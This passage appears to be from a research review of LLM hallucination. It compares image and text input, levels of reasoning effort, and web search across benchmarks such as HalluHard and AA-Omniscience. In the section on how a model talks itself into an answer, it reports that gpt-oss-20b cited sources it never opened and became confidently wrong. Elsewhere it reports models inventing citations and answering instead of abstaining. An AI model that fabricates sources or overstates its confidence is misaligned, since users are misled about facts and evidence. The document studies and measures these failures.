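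Photographs reduce accuracy more than images of printed text do. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "aces" and "gas tank" in 1,516 MMLU questions with pictures of those things. All 42 models became less accurate, by 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 47.4 points for the weakest model and 19.6 points on average. Restoring the words and adding blank images changed accuracy by at most one point, so the extra tokens didn't cause the drop. Pictures of the printed words reduced accuracy much less than pictures of the objects, which suggests that most of the loss came from difficulty recognizing the objects.

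Some of that loss comes from ambiguity in the pictures. Two people asked to pick the intended concept for each picture chose correctly about 90% of the time, and the average question contained 4.6 pictures. If their errors were independent, they would misread at least one picture in more than a third of the questions.

All these experiments measure accuracy, so a wrong answer counts the same as an abstention or a badly formatted reply. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) comes closer to measuring hallucination. The researchers inserted a false statement at the start of a model's reasoning, such as the wrong color for a cap in the photo, and checked whether the model corrected it before answering. They ran the test on ten open-weight models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly without the false statement. They then repeated the test, replacing the image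 with a written description or a data table.

| Source of the evidence | Corrected the error with an image | Corrected the error with text |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 69% | 79% |
| Math problems | 78% | 87% |

When the models failed to correct a false statement about a photo, they nearly always gave the wrong answer it implied. A harmless sentence in the same place left accuracy at 94%, so the interruption alone wasn't the cause. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, did slightly worse with text. The text versions also state the relevant fact, whereas the models have to find it in a photo, though each model had already done so once. The experiment shows that models check their reasoning against text more reliably than against photos, but it doesn't show how often they make such errors unprompted.

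An image can also make a model follow its evidence more closely. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a passage that contradicted their training, as text or as a picture of that text. Their published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the picture 2.5 times as often as the text on one dataset and 1.6 times as often on another. GPT-5.4 also followed the picture more often, but by a smaller margin, while the older LLaVA models followed the text more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was therefore more faithful to the passage when it was an image, which helps in a grounded task but produces more factual errors if the passage is false and the user wants the truth.

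### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test by Google researchers built around questions that are easy for people. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

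The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeat and variant, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. A model that misreads an image can base all its later reasoning on that mistake.

The 73% is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how much more often models fail on images. Suppose the models make 100 errors, 73 of them visual. If they made 730 attempts at visual questions and 270 at text questions, the error rate is 10% for both. If they made 500 attempts at each, the rates are 14.6% and 5.4%. The mix of questions also depends on earlier model errors, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong in four tries. Even separate error rates for visual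 and text questions would compare different sets of questions.

### Describing an image that isn't there

A model can also describe an image it never received, for example because an upload failed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on visual questions in 20 categories, without attaching any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers often add to visual benchmarks, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

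When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, it reported diseases much more often than normal results. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. Developers can prevent this by having their software check that an image has arrived before calling the model.

Four leading models also kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret images.

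Testers should not assume that an empty response is an abstention. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of questions when the image was missing. It also returned nothing for 38% of questions when the image was there, perhaps because the test limited most models to 128 tokens of output. The researchers therefore count empty responses separately from abstentions.

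### Speech

Models also tend to do worse with speech than with text, but much of the gap comes from one kind of task. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that four models answered spoken questions less accurately than the same questions in text. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), most of the loss came from puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. Without those puzzles, the Qwen model did 1.9 points better with speech than with text, and Phi-4 did 3.9 points worse. Transcribing the speech first raised accuracy on one test and lowered it on another. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice. On questions where sound mattered, two models did 27 and 34 points better with the recording, although part of that gain came from how they formatted their answers. These studies measured accuracy and didn't separate hallucinations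 from other errors.

### When converting to text does harm

A program that extracts only the text from a PDF may drop the figures and tables that contain the answer. *FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested such a program with 93 questions about eight research papers. On questions that needed a figure or table, the models often had hallucination rates of 60% to 80% or more, because they answered without the missing content. With a second system that used optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text, the rate on image questions fell to as low as 14% for Llama 3.3 70B.

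The improvement wasn't due to OCR alone, because the second system also used labels on the questions to find the right papers, while the first had to search for the relevant passages. The rates are probably also too high, because Hildebrand's team counted any incomplete answer as a hallucination unless the model abstained.

OCR can introduce errors that the model reading the text has no way to detect. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), OCR was 82.9% accurate on one type of document, but a model working from its output answered only 53.0% of the questions correctly. With perfect transcripts, it answered all of them correctly. A few wrong characters can lead to a wrong answer if they fall in a price or a date. Even a strong model can do worse when it transcribes an image first. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the math problems in Sun's test directly from the image, but only 68.2% from its own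 transcript.

Wang and colleagues had a model answer SimpleQA questions using either screenshots of Wikipedia pages or text that a program had extracted from them. Accuracy was 78.8% with screenshots and 71.6% or 60.7% with text, depending on the program. The choice of program made a bigger difference than the choice between screenshots and the better text. Screenshots did better partly because the system found the right page more often when it searched them.

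Replacing a photo with a description can also make a model's confidence less trustworthy. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that models became less accurate and much worse calibrated when they answered from a detailed caption instead of the image. A caption writer who doesn't know the question may leave out the detail needed to answer it.

### What does text-only input buy?

The benefit is clearest when the evidence already exists as text, such as an email, a contract or a database record. Sending the original text instead of a screenshot loses nothing unless the layout matters. Accuracy may improve by only a percentage point or two for a model that reads images well, but it can improve far more for a weaker one. None of these studies compares hallucination rates for Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on the same content as text and as an image, so the benefit for the newest models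 is unknown.

With photographs, the possible gain from using text instead is larger but harder to obtain. If a mechanic writes "the front wheel is missing", the model doesn't have to work that out from the image, which current models often get wrong. An automatic caption doesn't remove this risk, because the captioning model may report the wheel as present.

For charts and scanned pages, the best text input is the original data, such as the spreadsheet behind a chart. If only the image exists, a developer should test whether the model answers better from the image or from a transcript. Sending both can cause problems if they disagree. When Lee and colleagues gave 13 models conflicting text and images, 8 switched which one they favored overall on one dataset when the order changed. If a transcript has $1,800 where the scan has $1,300, the model's answer may depend on which came first.

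## Does longer reasoning reduce hallucination?

Longer reasoning reduces hallucination on some tasks and increases it on others. The reduction is clearest when the model can look things up. On closed-book questions, extra reasoning mostly changes how often a model answers, and a model that answers more questions usually gets more of them wrong.

Researchers have made three kinds of comparison, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing them. Some researchers compare the same model with reasoning on and off, some raise the reasoning effort of a model that is already reasoning, and some compare models trained to reason with ordinary ones.

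### How reasoning can help or harm

When a model reasons, it writes out its working before it answers. The working becomes part of the context, so it affects the probability of every later token, including those in the answer. Suppose a user asks how old the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature was on the day of the announcement. Without reasoning, the model has to produce the number in one step. If it reasons first, it can write down Jon Fosse's name, then his date of birth (29 September 1959), and then work out that he was 64. It can also check a draft answer against other things it has learned, or notice that it is unsure of the date of birth and tell the user.

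The same process can carry an error forward. If the model starts by writing "Haruki Murakami", it may recall his date of birth correctly, subtract correctly, and confidently answer 74. But in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, models often corrected false statements that the researchers had planted in their reasoning.

Reasoning can also increase hallucination by making a model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 obscure questions and answers only when its confidence is above 50%. If its confidence starts at 40%, it abstains on all of them. If a long search through its memory raises its confidence to 60% without finding any new information, it answers all of them and gets about 80 wrong. Useful reasoning would raise its confidence only on the 20 it can get right.

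Reasoning may also make the final answer longer, adding claims that could be false. For example, a model that has considered five causes of a headache may describe all five. Tests with one-fact answers, which supply most of the evidence on reasoning, can't detect this effect.

### Did training models to reason make them hallucinate more?

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%. o3's rate was more than twice that of the earlier o1, according to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*, which cites the *New York Times*.

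The comparison shows that one generation of reasoning models did worse than the previous one, which included o1. It doesn't include a non-reasoning model, so it can't show whether reasoning caused the increase.

The blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* argues that the cause lies earlier in OpenAI's training process. It points out that GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't design for complex reasoning, also declined fewer questions and hallucinated more than the Gemini and Claude models of the time. Models from different companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish the cause, but it does suggest that a model can reason and still be cautious.

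*AbstentionBench* (June 2025) provides more direct evidence against reasoning training. It tests whether models abstain when a question has no good direct answer, for example because nobody knows the answer or because the question leaves out a necessary detail. Reasoning training made models less likely to abstain, and almost any confident answer to such a question is false or unsupported. One plausible cause is that developers often teach reasoning with math and programming problems that all have solutions, so models get little practice at recognizing when they should stop trying to answer.

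Later models show that developers can reverse the effect. On SimpleQA, the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini, mainly because it abstained much more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar change in OpenAI's larger models on the older version of AA-Omniscience. At maximum effort, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Since Astra's accuracy was 63%, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 38% to 19%. All four models reason before answering, so the differences must come from something else in how OpenAI built and trained them.

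### What happens when reasoning is turned on?

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning removes differences in training. In *HalluHard*, the multi-turn test, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed about the same. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) also note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that turning reasoning on can help, though adding more soon brings little benefit.

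Zhao and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro show this flattening. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 256 to 1,024 tokens, both models' accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points. Doubling the limit from there added nothing. Part of the gain came from no longer cutting the models off, because they often could not finish their reasoning within the lowest limit. A developer who sets a very tight limit to save money may therefore lose answers the model could have given.

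### What happens when effort goes up?

The same study is the broadest test of whether *more* reasoning helps. Zhao and colleagues ran 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA, on the Parametric part of FACTS, and on FRAMES, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. The models had no documents or search. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in one of three ways, depending on the model:

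- They changed the reasoning effort setting, as for GPT-5 and o4-mini.
- They changed a budget of reasoning tokens, as for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.
- They added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop, which made it continue. They used this method for five small open-weight models.

Most of the models were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't get this instruction, because it made them abstain on more than 80% of questions. A grading model then marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It disagreed with human graders on 2 of 300 responses.

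Extra reasoning improved accuracy little. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed between low and high effort, although it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort. High effort more than doubled their token use but didn't improve accuracy further.

The share of wrong answers changed much more. The table shows the change on SimpleQA as the amount of reasoning increased, in percentage points of all questions:

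| Model | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

Every response is correct, wrong or an abstention, so if the share of correct answers stays the same, wrong answers can increase only if abstentions decrease. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this on individual questions. The model gpt-oss-20b had abstained at the lower effort on 95% of the SimpleQA questions where it hallucinated only at the higher effort. The two models that improved did so by abstaining more often. When Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating on a SimpleQA question, it abstained 93% of the time and answered correctly the other 7%.

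Zhao and colleagues don't explain why more reasoning made some models answer more often and others less often. The word "Wait" might prompt a model to express doubt, but of the five models that received it, only R1-Distill-Qwen-14B hallucinated less. That model also had more room to improve, since it still hallucinated more than some other small models even after the drop.

### How a model talks itself into an answer

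In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked what year AAAI, a scientific society for AI, honored a researcher. At low reasoning effort, the model considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", then cited the researcher's CV and a list on the society's website, neither of which it could open. By the end it was "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They also measured where the wrong final answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. On SimpleQA, it appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% at high effort.

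The model didn't necessarily settle on its answer sooner, because its reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort. If that ratio also holds for the questions it got wrong, the answer first appeared about three times as many tokens into the reasoning as at lower effort, and the text after it grew by an even larger factor. Some of that later text may have been real checking, but the appeal to a CV the model hadn't seen was not. The analysis covers only one small model, so we don't know how common this pattern is in larger ones.

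### Why reasoning can't supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the flat accuracy. It concerns facts that nobody could work out from the question, such as a private person's birthday. Information about the birthday passes from the training text to the model, from the model to its reasoning, and from the reasoning to the answer. Each step can lose information, but none can add any:

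I(fact; answer) ≤ I(fact; reasoning) ≤ I(fact; model)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts this limit into a minimum failure rate. If there are *m* equally likely answers, then

share of questions not answered correctly ≥ 1 − (I(fact; model) + 1)/log<sub>2</sub> *m*

If the training text contains nothing about the birthday, I(fact; model) is zero. With 365 possible dates, the model must then fail on at least 88% (1 − 1/8.5) of such questions, however long it reasons. The bound is loose, since a random guess fails 99.7% of the time.

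An abstention counts as a failure here, so the bound doesn't determine the hallucination rate. If at most 12% of responses can be correct, a model that answers half the questions must give false dates for at least 38% of all the questions, while a model that answers none never hallucinates. The theory therefore explains why longer reasoning doesn't help a model recall a fact it never learned, but not why the model answers instead of abstaining.

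The theory also does not rule out large gains on facts that a model has learned but fails to produce, as in the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues studied. Longer reasoning could in principle draw out such facts, as rewording the question does, but it rarely did so in the closed-book tests by Zhao and colleagues.

The theorem also covers methods that use extra computation for several short attempts instead of one long one. They can't add information either, but they can reduce hallucination by helping the system decide whether to answer. For example, Kalai and colleagues withheld answers that changed on a second attempt. For closed-book questions, that may be a better use of extra computation than a longer search for an answer.

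### AA-Omniscience at different effort settings

The models that Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2025, and some newer ones make better use of extra effort. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 11% and an accuracy of 58% at high effort.

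The rate nearly tripled, but it is a share of the questions the model missed, and the number of missed questions also depends on effort. The table converts the rates into shares of all questions, using an assumed accuracy of 49% for Carbon at medium effort. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from its accuracy and net score, so rounding may shift them by about a point, and the last column by several.

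| Setup | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Error rate on missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 49% | 2% | 49% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 77% | 13% | 10% | about 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 78% | 13% | 9% | about 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

For every 100 questions, Carbon gave about nine more correct answers and two or three more wrong ones at high effort than at medium effort. High effort is therefore better unless a wrong answer does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good. The answers Carbon gave were somewhat less reliable at high effort, with 7% wrong compared with about 4% at medium effort.

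Fable 5.2's accuracy rose by about a point at each step. Its share of wrong answers barely changed, and rounding could explain the whole difference.

GPT-6 Astra did no better on this kind of question at extra high effort than at high. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. A one-point drop means that the extra wrong answers outnumbered the extra correct ones by about one per 100 questions, although the scores are rounded and the true difference could be close to zero. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model produced 25.6 million tokens across the Intelligence Index at high effort and 32.3 million at extra high. Its overall score on the Index, which consists largely of longer tasks such as programming and office work, was 55 at both settings. At maximum effort, it produced 54.3 million tokens and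 scored 57.

Carbon's gain seems to conflict with the flat accuracy that Zhao and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that, at medium effort, Carbon withheld many answers it could have given. It left about half the questions without a full answer, and it could answer most of those it then attempted at high effort. A small model like gpt-oss-20b has learned fewer facts, so it is less likely to be right when it starts answering questions it used to decline. The choice of metric also makes the conflict look larger than it is. Carbon got much worse at high effort if judged only by Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, but most users would probably prefer its high-effort results.

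### Reasoning with evidence at hand

Extra reasoning helps much more when the model can search for the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find and require several pieces of evidence. They ran it at different levels of reasoning effort, with and without a search tool.

With search, more reasoning effort raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Among the questions the model answered, the error rate fell from 29% to 13%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy stayed the same and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. Since the model and the questions were the same, the difference must come from access to evidence.

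A model that works longer with a search tool can also run more searches, so the model in this experiment may have found more of the relevant documents rather than reasoned better about the ones it had. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to supply the same documents at every level of effort.

In such a grounded task, reasoning could either reduce hallucination or increase it. A model summarizing the article about TechCorp could use its reasoning to find the sentence that supports each claim and remove any claim that has none. It could also reason that a company that missed its revenue forecast will probably cut jobs, and then put the job cuts in the summary. The inference may be sensible, but the summary would then contain a claim that the article doesn't support.

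### Which effort setting does a published rate describe?

A published hallucination rate means little without the reasoning effort setting, because effort can change the rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) promises curves across effort levels instead of a single score. However, Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra carried a disclaimer that scores were "the maximum at any effort". Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

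Reporting the best score on each measure across effort settings can be especially misleading for hallucination, because a model may reach its highest accuracy at one setting and its fewest wrong answers at another. Reported this way, Carbon would look excellent, with 58% accuracy and 2% wrong answers, but no single setting gives both.

Users may also get a different effort setting from the one tested. Astra defaults to medium effort, where it produced a third as many tokens on the Intelligence Index as at maximum effort. A hallucination rate measured at maximum effort therefore may not apply to people who keep the default. Zhao and colleagues recommend publishing the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. If testers do this at every effort setting, developers can see whether extra reasoning produces more knowledge or only more guesses.

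## Do web search and supplied sources reduce hallucination?

Web search usually reduces hallucination, but it prevents invented sources more reliably than false claims about real ones. In *HalluHard* (February 2026), the multi-turn test, search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. If a user supplies the right documents, the model doesn't have to find them. But if the documents don't contain the answer, the model may still make one up.

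### How an answer based on search can go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds text that seems relevant to the question and puts it in the model's context before the model answers. The text may come from the web or from a private collection, such as a law firm's files.

One of HalluHard's legal questions concerns a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness would testify that, the night before, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Is the testimony admissible? US federal courts generally admit a person's statement of what they intend to do, and the classic case is *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892). A model with search would work through five steps, and it can fail at any of them:

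1. **Query.** The model writes a search query. If it searches for "alibi witness" instead of "statement of intent", it may never see the rule.
2. **Fetch.** A search engine returns links with short extracts, and software opens some of the pages. A page may be out of date or describe the law of another country. If the software can't open a PDF, the model has only the extract.
3. **Read.** The text enters the context, where the model may overlook the sentence that matters or mix up two cases.
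4. **Answer.** The model combines the pages with what it learned in training, and may add a plausible detail that none of the pages contains.
5. **Cite.** The model attaches sources to its claims. It may attach the wrong page, or write a citation from memory and get the year wrong.

Supplying the right documents removes the first two steps but not the other three, and a long set of documents can make the third step harder.

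Not every failure in this list produces a hallucination. If the model accurately repeats a page about a repealed rule, its claim is wrong but supported by the page. HalluHard treats this as a retrieval error because the model was faithful to the text it received.

### Missing sources and unsupported claims

A *reference failure* is a citation that has the wrong details or points to a source that doesn't exist. A *content failure* is a claim that the cited source doesn't support. Answering the mechanic question by citing a case that no court ever decided would be a reference failure. If a model cites *Hillmon* correctly but describes it as a murder trial, it makes a content failure, because the case was a dispute over life insurance.

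For example, in a response about SimpleQA, the closed-book test, the model cited the right paper with the right details but wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. In fact, the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

Reference failures are much easier to catch than claims the cited paper doesn't support. A reader can often check in a minute whether a paper exists, but has to read it to check whether it supports the claim. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims this way, because they first had to understand the papers.

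### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 starting questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, so that the models have probably seen them in training. The medical questions come from guidelines issued by bodies such as NICE, which advises England's health service.

For law, research and medicine, the test runs as follows:

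1. The model under test answers a starting question, with an instruction to cite a source for its factual claims.
2. A second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. It does this twice, so each conversation has three answers.
3. A third model extracts the claims that have citations, and the researchers sample up to five from each answer. They used 100 starting questions per field, which gives at most 1,500 claims per field for each model.
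4. A judge model looks for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and decides whether the citation is correct and whether the source supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of its decisions about content. If the model says that it needs to check a source, or that it is unsure what the source says, that doesn't count as a hallucination.

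Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks each whole response for packages, imports and functions that don't exist. For example, a model might call `pandas.read_jsonl`, which doesn't exist in the data-analysis library pandas. A response with even one such error counts as a hallucination. The researchers used all 200 programming questions, which gives 600 responses per model.

The overall average therefore combines a claim-level rate in three fields with a response-level rate in the fourth. With programming excluded, search cut the average from 71% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2.

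The claim-level rates also leave out claims without a citation. A model that cites a source only for its high-confidence claims could have a lower rate than a model that cites one for every claim, even if their answers contained the same number of false statements.

### What search changed in each field

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
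| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

GPT-5.2 used its default reasoning effort, medium, in all of these tests.

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where the models hallucinated most without it. It didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in programming, where hallucination rates rose slightly. Those increases are small enough to be due to chance, particularly since answers from the same conversation tend to share errors.

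The comparison probably overstates how much search would help someone who doesn't ask for sources. The legal test's instructions require citations down to the page or paragraph. A model without search has to produce these from memory, so it is likely to invent some.

The evidence on search also comes from only two models, both released in late 2025. The judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. Without search, the other models' average hallucination rates ranged from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. Larger models hallucinated less than smaller ones from the same family.

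### Why real sources don't solve the problem

For research questions, search reduced reference failures by a larger proportion than content failures. GPT-5.2's reference failures fell from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, while its content failures fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%.

These categories overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source correctly but misreport what it says:

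| Share of claims in research answers | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or cited wrongly | 28% | 6% | 39% | 7% |
| Source correct, claim unsupported | 47% | 46% | 45% | 23% |
| Both correct | 25% | 47% | 16% | 70% |

For GPT-5.2, nearly all of the improvement came from better references. The share of all claims that cited a real but unsupportive source hardly changed. Search still affected content, because GPT-5.2 cited real sources more often and the unsupported share of claims with a correct reference fell from 66% to 49%. With search, a real source cited by GPT-5.2 supported the claim only about half the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time for Opus 4.5.

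One likely reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from search results. A model can write a correct citation from a title and a short extract, but it usually needs the full paper to report the size of an experiment or the conditions under which a method failed. Without the paper, it may fill in those details with what is typical of such papers.

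The researchers also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT favored research papers. Opus 4.5's lower hallucination rate may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read. Those sources would probably suit a student who wants an overview, but a scientist who needs the original result might prefer GPT-5.2's sources and would have to check its claims more carefully.

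These rates are also per claim. At Opus 4.5's rate of about 30%, an answer with five cited claims would contain at least one hallucination 83% of the time if errors were independent, and less often if they cluster.

### Tools built for lawyers

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers can avoid some of these problems by searching a curated legal database instead of the open web. *Hallucination-free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the source of 200 of HalluHard's legal questions, tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. It counted as hallucinations any responses that got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support them. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was less often than GPT-4 without such a database, but still far too often for lawyers to use their answers without checking them.

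These figures aren't comparable with HalluHard's 33% for Opus 4.5 in law, because Magesh and colleagues graded whole responses and HalluHard grades single claims. The tests also date from 2024, and the companies may have changed their products since. A curated database can guarantee that its documents are real, but the model still has to choose the right ones and describe them accurately.

### Later turns and longer answers

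In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The researchers think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because the same wrong citations often came back. In research conversations, 20% of GPT-5.2's incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later (with reasoning turned off), but only 4% of Opus 4.5's did.

Opus 4.5 repeated so few references that copying can't be the whole explanation. The follow-up questions may also get harder. The model playing the user is told to be specific, so a conversation that starts with survival analysis may move to the assumptions of one particular method. Fewer sources cover such details, and the model being tested is less likely to recall them. The test can't separate the two causes because it doesn't put the same follow-up questions to a model without the earlier answers.

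In programming conversations, the hallucination rate fell in later turns. These conversations tend to begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent a package. So whether a longer conversation raises the rate depends on what the later questions ask for, as well as on the number of turns.

Extra reasoning had an uneven effect. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so most of the drop came from turning reasoning on at all. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Over all four fields, the reasoning model averaged 76.8% and the ordinary one 75.8%.

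More effort also produced longer answers with more citations. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate stayed near 45% at every setting, but it cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort. The researchers sample at most five claims from each answer, so the measured rate doesn't reflect the extra length. At the same rate per claim, longer answers contain more hallucinations in total.

### Obscure facts are riskier than invented ones

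In a separate test, the researchers used 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Some were about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and others were about ones the researchers had made up. Both kinds used the same templates. For example, one question is about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another is about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an artwork that doesn't exist.

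Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure real ones. A made-up title does not appear in the training text, so the model may detect that it has no information about it. A real but obscure painting may appear just often enough for the model to recognize the name without having learned the dimensions. The researchers link this to the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe, since a guess about a real painting has some chance of being right.

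The result suggests that a test using only fictional people and products would underestimate how often a model misleads users, because users mostly ask about things that exist. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning enabled, especially on the obscure items, while the DeepSeek models abstained less.

The programming results fit the same pattern. Python is far more common online than Elixir. GPT-5.2 without reasoning hallucinated in 22.7% of Python responses and 44.0% of Elixir responses. With both reasoning and search, the rates were 11.3% and 18.0%. Search is most useful for obscure facts because the model only has to find one good page, whereas learning a fact in training usually requires seeing it on many pages.

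### Why HalluHard doesn't give an everyday rate

A user who asks Opus 4.5 ordinary questions with search turned on shouldn't expect 30% of its claims to be hallucinated. The researchers built the test to stay difficult for models that can search, and several of their choices raise the rate:

- Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Most people ask about better-known subjects.
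- Some programming questions ask for more than may exist. One requests five Scala libraries that use a "gossip protocol" to synchronize a cluster of computers. If a model can find only two, it has to admit that or invent three.
- The judge accepts no partial credit. In law, a citation fails if any stated detail is wrong, so a real case with the wrong page number counts as a hallucination.
- A claim with several parts fails if the source doesn't support one of them, even if that part is true and another source would confirm it.

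The last two rules make sense for a legal brief, where a judge may look up the exact page. But they mean that the rate isn't the share of claims that are false, because a harmless error in a page number counts as much as an invented precedent.

The choice of questions can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. The HalluHard paper notes that the GPT-5 family reached a rate of about 1% without search on LongFact, a set of questions about well-documented topics. GPT-5 averaged 71.8% on HalluHard. The two tests use different graders as well as different questions, so the gap doesn't measure difficulty alone. HalluHard is most useful for comparing two setups on the same hard questions, such as one model with and without search.

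### When the source doesn't contain the answer

Search often returns a page on the right subject that lacks the fact the user wants. A model should then report that the fact is missing, but it is prone to substituting something similar, because the page usually contains a number, name or date of the right kind.

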